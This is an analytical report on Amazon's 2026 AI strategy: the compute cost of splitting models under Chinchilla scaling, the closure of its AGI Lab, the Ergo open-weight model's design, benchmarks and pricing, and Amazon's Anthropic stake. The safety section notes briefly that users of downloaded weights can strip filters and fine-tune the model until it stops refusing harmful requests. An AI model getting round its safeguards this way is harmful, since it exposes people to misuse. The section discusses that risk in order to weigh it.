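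### How much does it cost to split the chips?

Amazon makes its own AI chips but does not have enough to meet demand. In 2026 Amazon reported that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3. They had also reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from being widely available. Amazon cannot rent a chip to a customer while training a model on it, so even its own teams have to compete for chips.

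A well-known formula gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by dividing its chips among several models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of the researchers was Erich Elsen, later a co-founder of Adept. They measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and fitted this formula:

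*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments.

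Training a model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed computing budget, developers can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text at about the same rate. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, and their finding is often called the Chinchilla scaling law.

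If a developer chooses the best *N* and *D* for its computing budget *C*, both reducible terms fall in proportion to *C* raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a power of about −0.154. If a company splits its budget equally among four models, each model's reducible loss is therefore about 24% higher (4^0.154 ≈ 1.24) than that of the single model it could have trained.

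In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a mistake in the published values. They reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. With the new values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the formula gives a somewhat larger penalty for splitting the budget.

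| Equal models sharing the budget | Extra reducible loss for each, published values | Extra reducible loss for each, re-estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |
| 8 | 38% | 45% |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the same experiments with a power of −1/6, which would make the figure for four models 26%. These estimates agree well, but they all rest on one set of training runs from 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the constants also depend on details such as which parameters researchers count.

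Most of the loss is not reducible, so a 28% increase in reducible loss raises total loss only slightly. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a quarter of the computing power, a developer could train a model half that size on half as many tokens. Under the re-estimated formula, total loss would rise from 1.97 to 2.02, or about 2%.

Small differences in loss can still matter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model trained less efficiently with the same computing power. By the re-estimated formula, Gopher's reducible loss was about 16% higher than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. This is only one comparison between two old models, but it suggests that splitting a budget four ways could produce a difference customers would notice.

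Amazon has not published how it divided its computing power among the Nova models, but the split was surely not equal, because small models like Micro need far less than a flagship. If all the other models together had used 30% of the computing power, the flagship would have had only 6% or 7% more reducible loss than if it had used everything. So concentration helps a lot only if the discontinued models were using a large share of the chips. The formula also covers only the first stage of training on text. It cannot predict how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, or how much computing power Amazon saved by giving up image and video generation.

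### Google made the same argument

Leading researchers are scarce too, and Google had reorganized its work on large models partly for that reason. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told the podcast Latent Space he had written a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". One part of Google was building language models, and another was building models that could also handle images. DeepMind, a separate lab that Google owned, had its own projects, including Chinchilla. Dean complained that this divided Google's best people as well as its computing power. He said the memo was the origin of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google merged its two AI labs in 2023, and Dean told Fortune (2024) that it could now "pool the compute" for one large effort.

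During the podcast, the host put a similar argument to Dean. It came from an earlier guest, David Luan, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google and had appeared on Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* while running Adept. Luan had said that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, while Google gave everyone a share of the computing power. Dean said he somewhat agreed. Luan later became the founding head of the AGI Lab, and Amazon made much the same case for concentration when it closed the lab.

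Dean also thought that a single general model would usually beat specialized ones. Google used specialized systems for International Mathematical Olympiad problems one year and a general Gemini model the next. If this holds more widely, a company that drops its specialized models may not lose much in the long run.

But Google and Amazon combined their work in different ways. Google wanted Gemini to handle text, images and other media from the start, so it brought the work of its separate teams into one model. Amazon reportedly stopped developing Nova 2 Omni, its nearest equivalent to Gemini. It put its people and chips into Ergo, which does not do what the discontinued models did. Ergo reads and writes only text, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory's summary of the release.

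Concentration also doesn't guarantee that good researchers will stay. In August 2026 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis covered a group of departures from Gemini, including those of Dean and Oriol Vinyals, another of its leaders. The newsletter argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because the company had allocated its computing power badly. That is harsh, since its models are still among the strongest available. But the departures show that a lab with a single large project can lose much of that project's leadership at once.

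### Designing the model and the chip together

Jassy said the purpose of the reorganization was to improve models and chips together. A model's speed depends on how well its calculations suit the chip. Model designers can choose layer sizes and number formats that a chip handles efficiently, and chip designers can add hardware for the operations that slow the next model down. Chips take years to design, so it helps if the two groups share their plans early. DeSantis was an obvious person to connect them because he already managed Annapurna Labs.

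He also saw efficiency as central to progress in AI. According to Amazon, he said at a conference in Paris on June 17, 2026, that AI needed "a couple more orders of magnitude" of improvement, or a hundredfold, before it would be truly transformative. He also expected new designs to replace the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. That change would be easier for a company that controls both the model and the chip.

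There is some evidence that Amazon designed Ergo this way. Amazon optimized it to run on the company's own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The evidence is weaker for training. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, reported that Amazon post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included Trainium, so it could have done much of the work on other companies' chips.

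This argument supports close cooperation between the model and chip teams more than it supports having only one model. Amazon could have designed several models for Trainium. A single model does simplify the work, because text, image and video models can need different optimizations. But AWS also rents Trainium to customers who run other models, so Amazon cannot design the chip around Ergo alone.

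### The risks of a single model

A company that depends on one large model has no other model of its own to use if that one performs poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that developers can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. Developers can reduce the risk by using small experiments to forecast the model's loss. But a model with the expected loss can still be poor at following instructions or using software, and a developer may discover this only after spending most of the budget.

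Amazon limited this risk by keeping several smaller Nova models, and it could still sell other developers' models on Bedrock. The Next Web described DeSantis as concentrating on "fewer frontier bets", which is a little more accurate than saying he had put everything into one. But as far as is publicly known, Amazon had no other large model in development, so if Ergo had failed, its own models would all have been small or ageing.

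Amazon had also wanted some of the products it gave up, such as video generation for its advertising business. Ergo cannot make videos. It also cannot replace the model behind Nova Act, Amazon's browser agent, because Nova Act works from screenshots and Ergo does not accept images. Until Ergo accepts images, Amazon has to maintain a second model or give up Nova Act.

Some customers prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Developers build small models for this market by training them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter calls for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. The extra training costs more than the model's quality alone would justify, but the developer saves money every time someone uses the model.

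Nova had done best in this area, with Nova 2 Lite. The 1,000 long requests in the earlier example would cost $13 with Ergo at its launch price, compared with $5.50 with Nova 2 Lite. Amazon could answer that a strong large model helps it make better small ones through distillation, as it did when it distilled Pro from Premier. The concentration on one model would then be temporary. Amazon has not announced any smaller models distilled from Ergo.

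### Focus, retreat, savings or departures?

People have explained the July 2026 cuts in four main ways, and more than one explanation may be right.

Amazon said it wanted to focus, telling GeekWire in a statement that it was cutting roles "so we can move faster on what counts". PYMNTS reported that Business Insider took a similar view, as did eWeek, which thought Amazon was becoming more selective about where it put its resources. The timing supports this explanation. Amazon had appointed Abbeel seven months before the layoffs and scheduled most of the Nova shutdowns in March. Abbeel's team then released a model at re:Invent, as Business Insider's sources had said it would. Amazon seems to have been following an existing plan rather than one invented in July to explain the layoffs.

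The Next Web argued that Amazon "has stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself" and would make its money from infrastructure and agents for businesses. The Decoder, however, wrote that Amazon was not leaving the race.

Part of the disagreement is about what "retreat" means. Amazon cut its range of models, but DeSantis had described a more ambitious goal for its best one only a month earlier. The release of Ergo makes the talk of a retreat look slightly better founded than it did in July. Ergo is a serious model, but it is not yet what DeSantis said he wanted. Amazon sells it mainly on speed, price and open weights. On the company's internal software engineering test, Ergo beat every other open-weights model but scored about 20 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Amazon, 2026).

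Analysts were similarly divided after the release. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency and realized it needed "to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards". Mike Gualtieri of Forrester thought Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Cost cutting is harder to judge. Amazon had a reason to save money, since The Next Web reported that its free cash flow had fallen 95%. But saving on salaries alone is a poor explanation, because the amount was tiny compared with Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026, which rose from about $200 billion to $220 billion. Even if the AGI Lab had still employed its peak of 80 people, at $1 million each per year, closing it would have saved $80 million a year, or 0.04% of the lower forecast.

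Saving on chips is more plausible. If Amazon stops training a model, it can give the chips to FMR or rent them to customers. Business Insider's sources said that computing power was moving to FMR, but nobody has published how much. Amazon could also have rented some of the chips to customers.

The remaining explanation is that the lab closed because its leaders had left. The Next Web emphasized that both Prasad and Luan had gone before the layoffs. A research group that loses its founder and the executive above him has fewer people to defend its budget. But Amazon kept the lab open for five months after Luan left, and the lab was still publishing research in the spring. The change of plan may also have caused Luan's departure, if he could see that the new organization had other priorities.

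Departures are also a poor explanation for what happened to Nova. Prasad had led the work on all the models, yet Amazon kept some and dropped others. It is still developing its speech models, which suggests it judged each product separately.

Overall, the best-supported explanation is that Amazon wanted to focus its efforts. The departures probably made it easier to close the lab in particular. Internal records would give a fuller answer.

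| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | FMR received most of the chips and researchers that Nova and the lab gave up | FMR stayed about the same size after July |
| Retreat | Amazon cut the total computing power for its own models, or lowered its goals for FMR | A larger model in training that is meant to match the best closed ones |
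| Cost cutting | Managers set a savings target first and then chose the teams to cut | The budget for Amazon's own models rose in 2026 |
| Leaders leaving | Plans from before February that kept the lab open through 2026 | A decision to close the lab made while Luan was still there |

Amazon is unlikely to publish such records, but its next large model will provide some evidence. DeSantis's "coming year" runs until about June 2027. If FMR releases a model by then that competes with the best closed models, Ergo will look like a first step. Another model sold mainly on price would suggest that Amazon has settled for a lower goal than DeSantis described.

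## How good is Ergo, the model this effort produced?

Ergo is one of the best open-weight models in the world and, on nearly every test Amazon reported, the best from a US developer. It is well behind the leading closed models, which customers can use only through a hosted service, and the gap is widest on long tasks. Amazon built Ergo for software engineering and for agents that do office work.

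### How Ergo works

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion of them for each token. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into smaller networks that it activates only as needed (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). For each token, Ergo uses 8 experts selected from 256, plus one that is always active (Aleinikov, 2026, *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*). A conventional model of the same size would use all its parameters for every token and need about 20 times as much computation.

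The design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. The smallest version of Ergo is a 626-gigabyte download and the most precise is 2.22 terabytes, so a company needs a cluster of AI chips to run it.

Ergo can take in about a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000 in one answer. Amazon says it produces more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3, the company's current AI chip. At that speed, the longest possible answer would take about five minutes.

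A new system called Trainium3SR is faster because it divides the work between two kinds of chip. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, but it usually writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory, about 31 gigabytes in Ergo's smallest version, so memory speed often limits writing speed. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Trainium3 processes the prompt and a new chip with a lot of fast built-in memory writes the output. Amazon says this raises Ergo's speed to as much as 2,200 tokens per second, which would cut the time needed to write the longest answer to about a minute.

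Amazon designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The faster mode, Turbo, is only in limited preview and has no announced price. DeSantis said the company would add capacity in the new year and adapt other developers' models to the system.

In its standard mode on Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million returned. Aleinikov gives prices of $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's best models. Agents resend the same material at every step, and providers charge less for text they have already processed. That repeated text costs 3 cents per million tokens with Ergo and 20 cents with Opus 5.5.

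### Why does Amazon give the weights away?

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some US companies are reluctant to depend on them. DeSantis said customers were concerned about security, regulation and continuity of supply (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried there was "a gap" for a capable open-weight model from a trusted US organization.

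Demand for open weights was also growing fast. Millward reported that open-weight models' share of token traffic on a service run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only one company's customers, but they suggest that Amazon's timing was good.

Amazon can give Ergo away because it makes money from running models, which Fried pointed out is an advantage over companies that only develop them. Customers who choose Ergo may still rent the Amazon chips that Amazon has optimized it for. TechCrunch, as quoted by Slashdot, found it "a little unclear" how easy Ergo would initially be to run elsewhere. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, wrote that running it in-house costs more, but that some businesses accept the extra cost to keep control of their data.

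The license protects this business. Anyone may run, modify and redistribute Ergo without a fee, subject to an acceptable use policy. But a company that offers Ergo as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The limit applies to all revenue, not just revenue from Ergo. Every large cloud provider far exceeds this limit, so Amazon's main competitors cannot sell access to Ergo without Amazon's consent.

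This makes Ergo less open than some rivals. Inkling 2 Small, from the US startup Thinking Machines Lab, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no such revenue limit.

### The results Amazon published

Amazon reported results on twelve tests, three of them private tests of its own. The table compares Ergo with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest open-weight rival, and with three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores marked † come from independently run leaderboards. Amazon ran the other tests.

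| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon's private tests** | | | | | |
| AI SWE (software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| **Public coding tests** | | | | | |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
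| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3† | 69.9† | 65.5† |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2† | 65.2† | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 | 63.5† | 54.8 |
| **Public science and machine-learning tests** | | | | | |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6† | 57.5 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| **Public tests of professional work** | | | | | |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0† | 73.3† | 69.5† | 76.4† | 68.5† |
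| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | 1615† | 1672† | 1797† | 1783† | 1570† |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on two of the twelve tests, DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, by less than three points each time. It beats Fable 5.2 only on GDPval-AA, where most of the models score between 82 and 91.

Only AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA have independent scores for every model. Ergo is about level with Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA but 182 points behind on Briefcase-AA. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Ergo's work would beat Opus 5.5's in about one comparison in four.

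Amazon's tests also leave out general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives general tests a quarter of the weight in the company's index. One of them uses 3,000 questions to measure how often a model is right and how often it makes up an answer. Amazon's table has nothing similar, so it can't show how reliably Ergo answers factual questions.

### Why the lead on DeepSWE disappears elsewhere

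Ergo is 2.9 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 19.9 points behind on AI SWE. One possible reason is that public tests become less useful as models train on them. Their questions, and sometimes their answers, circulate online and can end up in training data. Developers may also train models on tasks similar to those in well-known tests. Amazon kept its private tasks out of Ergo's training for this reason and considers them the most objective measure of how the model will perform for customers.

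But Ergo also does badly on several public tests. Opus 5.5 scores about twice as high as Ergo on FrontierSWE v2 and nearly three times as high on ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench Science. If familiarity with public tests were the main explanation, Ergo should have done better on those too.

A better explanation is that DeepSWE no longer separates strong models well. GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessor GPT-5.5 by only two points on DeepSWE, 71.2 to 69.2, but by more than 25 points on AI SWE. When most good models can do most of a test's tasks, the remaining differences may come from a few odd or faulty ones. Ergo's small lead over Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence that it is the better programmer.

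Long tasks are also harder because errors accumulate. The two scores on very long tasks imply, by the simple formula applied earlier to Nova Act, that Ergo makes errors about five times as often as Fable 5.2 (ln 0.205 / ln 0.726 ≈ 5). Part of the gap in scores may instead arise because Fable 5.2 is better at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

Fable 5.2 is also unusually good at long tasks. Its score falls by about 6 points, from 78.7 on AI SWE to 72.6 on Ultra Long Horizon, while Opus 5.5 drops by 25 points and Ergo by 45. Amazon sells Ergo as a model for long, autonomous work, so its large drop is its most important weakness.

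### How far can readers trust Amazon's private tests?

Nobody outside Amazon can inspect the tasks in its private tests or check the grading. Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, including retail and chip design, so they may resemble Amazon's code more than a customer's. If Ergo learned from similar code, it would have an advantage on these tests even if the exact tasks were kept out of training. Developers can also tune a model to a private test without training on it by trying several versions and releasing the one that scores best.

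These doubts matter little for the comparison with closed models, because Ergo scores less than a third as much as a competitor on the test. A company trying to make its product look good would not create a test with that result.

They matter more for the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi leads on eight of the nine public tests, and Ergo leads on all three private ones. Kimi's developers may have trained it to do well on public tests, in which case Amazon's private tasks would give a fairer result. Ergo may also have an advantage on tasks from Amazon. An outside test with new tasks from other companies would help settle this.

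Until then, the independent results favor Kimi. It leads Ergo by 3.3 points on AutomationBench-AA and by 57 Elo points on Briefcase-AA, which would mean winning about 58% of their comparisons. Its biggest lead in coding is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it beats Ergo by 17 points and comes within two points of Opus 5.5. Ergo's only public win is on FrontierSWE v2, by about two points.

Amazon's claim to have the leading US open-weight model is stronger. Ergo beats the other US models in the comparison on every test except GDPval-AA, where it comes sixth of eight open-weight models. But the US competition was weaker than it might sound. In May 2026 the best US open-weight model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026). Nemotron also uses 55 billion parameters at a time, yet it scored only 4.1 on AI SWE. That could mean Amazon's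 test setup didn't suit it, but it scored just 3.0 on the independent AutomationBench-AA as well.

### Is Ergo 50% faster?

Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes to complete an AI SWE task, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and calls this "50% faster". The figure is correct as a rate, since Ergo would finish about 52% more tasks in an hour, but each task takes only 34% less time on average.

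Ergo's cost advantage over Kimi is smaller, at $1.41 per task against $1.58. Ergo also solves more of these tasks, so the gap widens to about $2.16 against $2.70 per solved task.

According to The Rundown AI, AWS also says that Ergo completed these tasks 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 and at a tenth of the cost. That implies Opus took about 50 minutes and cost about $14 per task. Opus 5.5's prices are only four to seven times Ergo's, so Opus must also have used more tokens.

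Ergo is not always the cheaper choice, however, because failed tasks cost money too. Ergo fails on 34.6% of AI SWE tasks and Opus 5.5 on 14.7%, so if an engineer has to step in after every failure, Ergo requires about 20 more interventions per 100 tasks. Ergo saves about $12.70 per task, so Opus becomes cheaper overall if each failure costs more than about $64 to fix, which is less than many companies pay for an hour of an engineer's time.

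Wood argued that speed can improve results, because a faster agent has time to test and correct its work. In the 50 minutes that Opus 5.5 needs for one attempt, Ergo could make three for less than a third of the cost. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, but in practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, so the approach works best when an automatic check can do that.

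Turbo mode also will not speed up whole tasks as much as it speeds up writing, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for other software, such as tests of its code. If Ergo spent half of its 14.3 minutes writing, writing 5.5 times as fast would cut the task to about 8.5 minutes.

### Early results from outside Amazon

The largest outside ranking so far is the Agent Arena Index, which combines users' experience with task results from millions of sessions. On December 4, Ergo scored 1,108 and ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). These rankings roughly match Amazon's tests, where Ergo also scored near the top of the open models and well below the best closed ones.

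Ergo was only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time and did better in general chat. Ergo had been out for three days, so its position could easily change. Its median cost per task was $0.28, about 40% less than MiniMax-M4's, previously the lowest of any open model.

Hashimoto (2026), a Japanese engineer writing on the developer site Qiita, tested Ergo on Bedrock within hours of its release. He compared eight open-weight models on 40 questions he wrote in Japanese, asking each one twice. Ergo got 78 of 80 answers right and tied for third. Kimi K3.1 got all 80, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

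His speed measurements are more useful. Ergo produced about 290 tokens per second, including its reasoning, which is fast but well below the advertised 400. Kimi K3.1 was almost as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim, reported by Fried, that Ergo was more than twice as fast as models of similar ability. Speeds on a shared service vary, and launch day may have been unusually busy.

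Hashimoto also found two problems that Amazon's benchmarks would not reveal. Ergo sends nothing while it reasons, so he sometimes waited about 12 seconds for a long answer to start. It also once answered a Japanese question entirely in Chinese, and another time mixed in Korean words. The extra reasoning made Ergo about 6.6 times as expensive on his questions as DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model, so a low price per token does not make it cheap for simple questions.

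### What safety testing did Amazon publish?

All twelve tests in Amazon's launch results measure ability, not how often Ergo helps with dangerous requests or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. Launch reports by Fried, Millward and The Rundown AI also give no safety test results for Ergo.

Amazon has been more specific about the Nova models. Its document on testing them lists automated benchmarks, expert *red teaming* (in which specialists try to make a model behave harmfully) and *uplift studies* (which measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it). Amazon says it uses such methods on its frontier models "as appropriate", so it is unclear which of them it used on Ergo.

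The company's Frontier Model Safety Framework, first published in February 2025, sets thresholds for three dangerous abilities:

- helping a non-expert to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit serious software flaws
- fully automating the development of frontier AI models

Amazon committed not to deploy a model that crosses one of these thresholds without suitable safeguards. Ergo is probably far from the third threshold, given its score of 24.5 on FrontierML. Cyberattacks are a more realistic concern because Ergo is good at programming, but coding tests don't directly measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

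Open weights make the safeguards harder to maintain. On Bedrock, Amazon can filter requests, block an abusive customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model, as it did with Nova Reel. It can't do any of this with a downloaded copy, and the user can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. According to Millward, AWS makes people who download or fine-tune Ergo responsible for testing and safeguarding their versions. The acceptable use policy gives Amazon legal grounds to object to misuse, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

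Amazon's tests therefore need to measure what Ergo can do after someone deliberately removes its safeguards, and to leave a margin for better tools that people may build around it later. Amazon cannot recall the copies, so a mistake would be permanent.

The added risk may still be small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on most public tests, was already available to download, so a criminal with enough computing power had access to a model about as capable. Ergo would add to the danger mainly if it were better than Kimi at something harmful, and a safety evaluation could check that. Open weights also let outside researchers study the model directly. Legitimate customers benefit too, because a company that downloads Ergo can keep using it even if Amazon retires it, whereas Nova Reel's customers had to find another model.

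### Has Amazon caught up?

In June, DeSantis hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year. Among open-weight models, Ergo already is. It is probably a little behind Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, but it ranks first or second among the open models on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests. Anyone can use Ergo, unlike Nova 2 Pro, which few customers could try.

Amazon has not caught up with the closed models. At the launch, DeSantis admitted that Ergo falls a little short of the newest closed models but called it "close", according to Gillin. "Close" is a fair description of its results on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but not on most of the other tests.

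He also said Ergo was ahead of the best models "from just a few months ago", and Amazon's results support this for the two older models it tested. Ergo beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven. By that measure, Ergo is about one generation behind.

One generation is a large gap at the current rate of progress. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo scores nearly four times as high as Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 scores more than ten times as high. Wood told Fried that Ergo was only the first model from a new "production line". To catch up, the next one will have to improve on Ergo by more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improve in the meantime.

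## Why build a frontier model while backing Anthropic?

Amazon helps finance the two companies whose models most clearly beat Ergo. It has put $18 billion into Anthropic and committed $50 billion to OpenAI. It also rents computing power to both and sells their models on Bedrock, so it makes money when a customer picks Claude over Ergo.

These partnerships bring in money and give AWS better models to sell, but Amazon has little control over what its partners do. Its own model gives Amazon a fallback and a cheap product that it fully controls. That is probably worth the cost, although a chip shortage makes the cost higher than it looks.

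### The agreements with Anthropic

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023. It committed a second $4 billion in late 2024, for a total of $8 billion. In return, AWS became Anthropic's primary partner for training models, and Anthropic agreed to use Trainium chips, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Amazon remained a minority investor without a seat on the board.

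The two companies then launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon says no AI cluster was larger at the time. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude.

On April 20, 2026, the companies announced a much larger agreement:

- Amazon invested $5 billion at once and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones.
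- Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.
- Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the industry measures data centers by the power they can draw.)
- AWS customers would be able to use Anthropic's full developer platform through their existing AWS accounts.

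Amazon got a good price for its $5 billion investment in Anthropic, paying less than half as much per share as other investors had offered. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, while the other offers valued it at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic badly needed computing power because demand for Claude was straining its service, and it may have accepted the low price partly for that reason.

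The terms have changed since April. Amazon invested another $5 billion before the end of June, leaving $15 billion of the promised $20 billion still to be invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

| Period | New money from Amazon | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Later in the second quarter of 2026 | $5 billion | $18 billion |
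| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | Up to $33 billion |

Anthropic also gave a firmer figure for its side of the deal in the filings for its stock market listing. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage".

Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at that price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Fortune). Amazon still holds *convertible notes*, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6% and add roughly $128 billion to the stake's value.

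The notes are so valuable because Amazon fixed their terms early. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price converts into shares worth about $40. A 12% ownership cap limits further conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the offering. Since Amazon already owns 14.6%, the cap must count shares differently, perhaps by including some that Anthropic hasn't issued yet.

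Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest owners, but its shares in the company carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary voting power, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

### How the money moves

Money passes between the two companies in three ways:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic for notes and shares.
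2. Anthropic pays AWS for computing power.
3. AWS customers buy Claude through their AWS accounts. AWS keeps a fee and Anthropic gets the rest.

The third has become very important to Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In April more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS.

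The commitment Anthropic announced in April averages $10 billion a year in spending on AWS. At that rate, Anthropic would spend as much in about 16 months as the $13 billion Amazon had invested in it by April. The firmer figure of $110 billion averages $11 billion a year. That is about 6% of AWS's annual sales at their current rate, according to Liverance (2026) in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*.

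However, the payments will not be that even. Anthropic pays as Amazon delivers the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), and less than a fifth of the 5 gigawatts is due by the end of 2026, so most of the money should come later.

These payments are also revenue, not profit. AWS has to buy chips, put up buildings and pay for electricity before it earns anything from Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of about 39% (Amazon, 2026). At that margin, Anthropic's $11 billion a year would produce about $4.3 billion of operating income, and Amazon would need a little over four years, not 20 months, to earn back its $18 billion from computing alone.

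The true margin could be lower, because a customer this large can usually demand a discount, or higher, because AWS may earn more from renting out its own chips than from renting out Nvidia's.

### Why the stake distorts Amazon's profits

Amazon has gained far more from its stake in Anthropic than it has earned from sales to the company. At $83 a share, its shares and remaining notes were together worth about $289 billion, roughly four years of AWS's operating income at its third-quarter pace.

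Amazon keeps this gain out of its *operating income*, which measures what it earns from running its businesses. It revalues the notes every quarter, but the change goes into a balance sheet item called "accumulated other comprehensive income" and does not affect profit. When Amazon exchanges notes for shares, the accumulated gain moves into "other income" and raises its profit. Amazon valued its preferred stock at the last price observed in a deal, then recorded a gain when a new funding round set a higher price.

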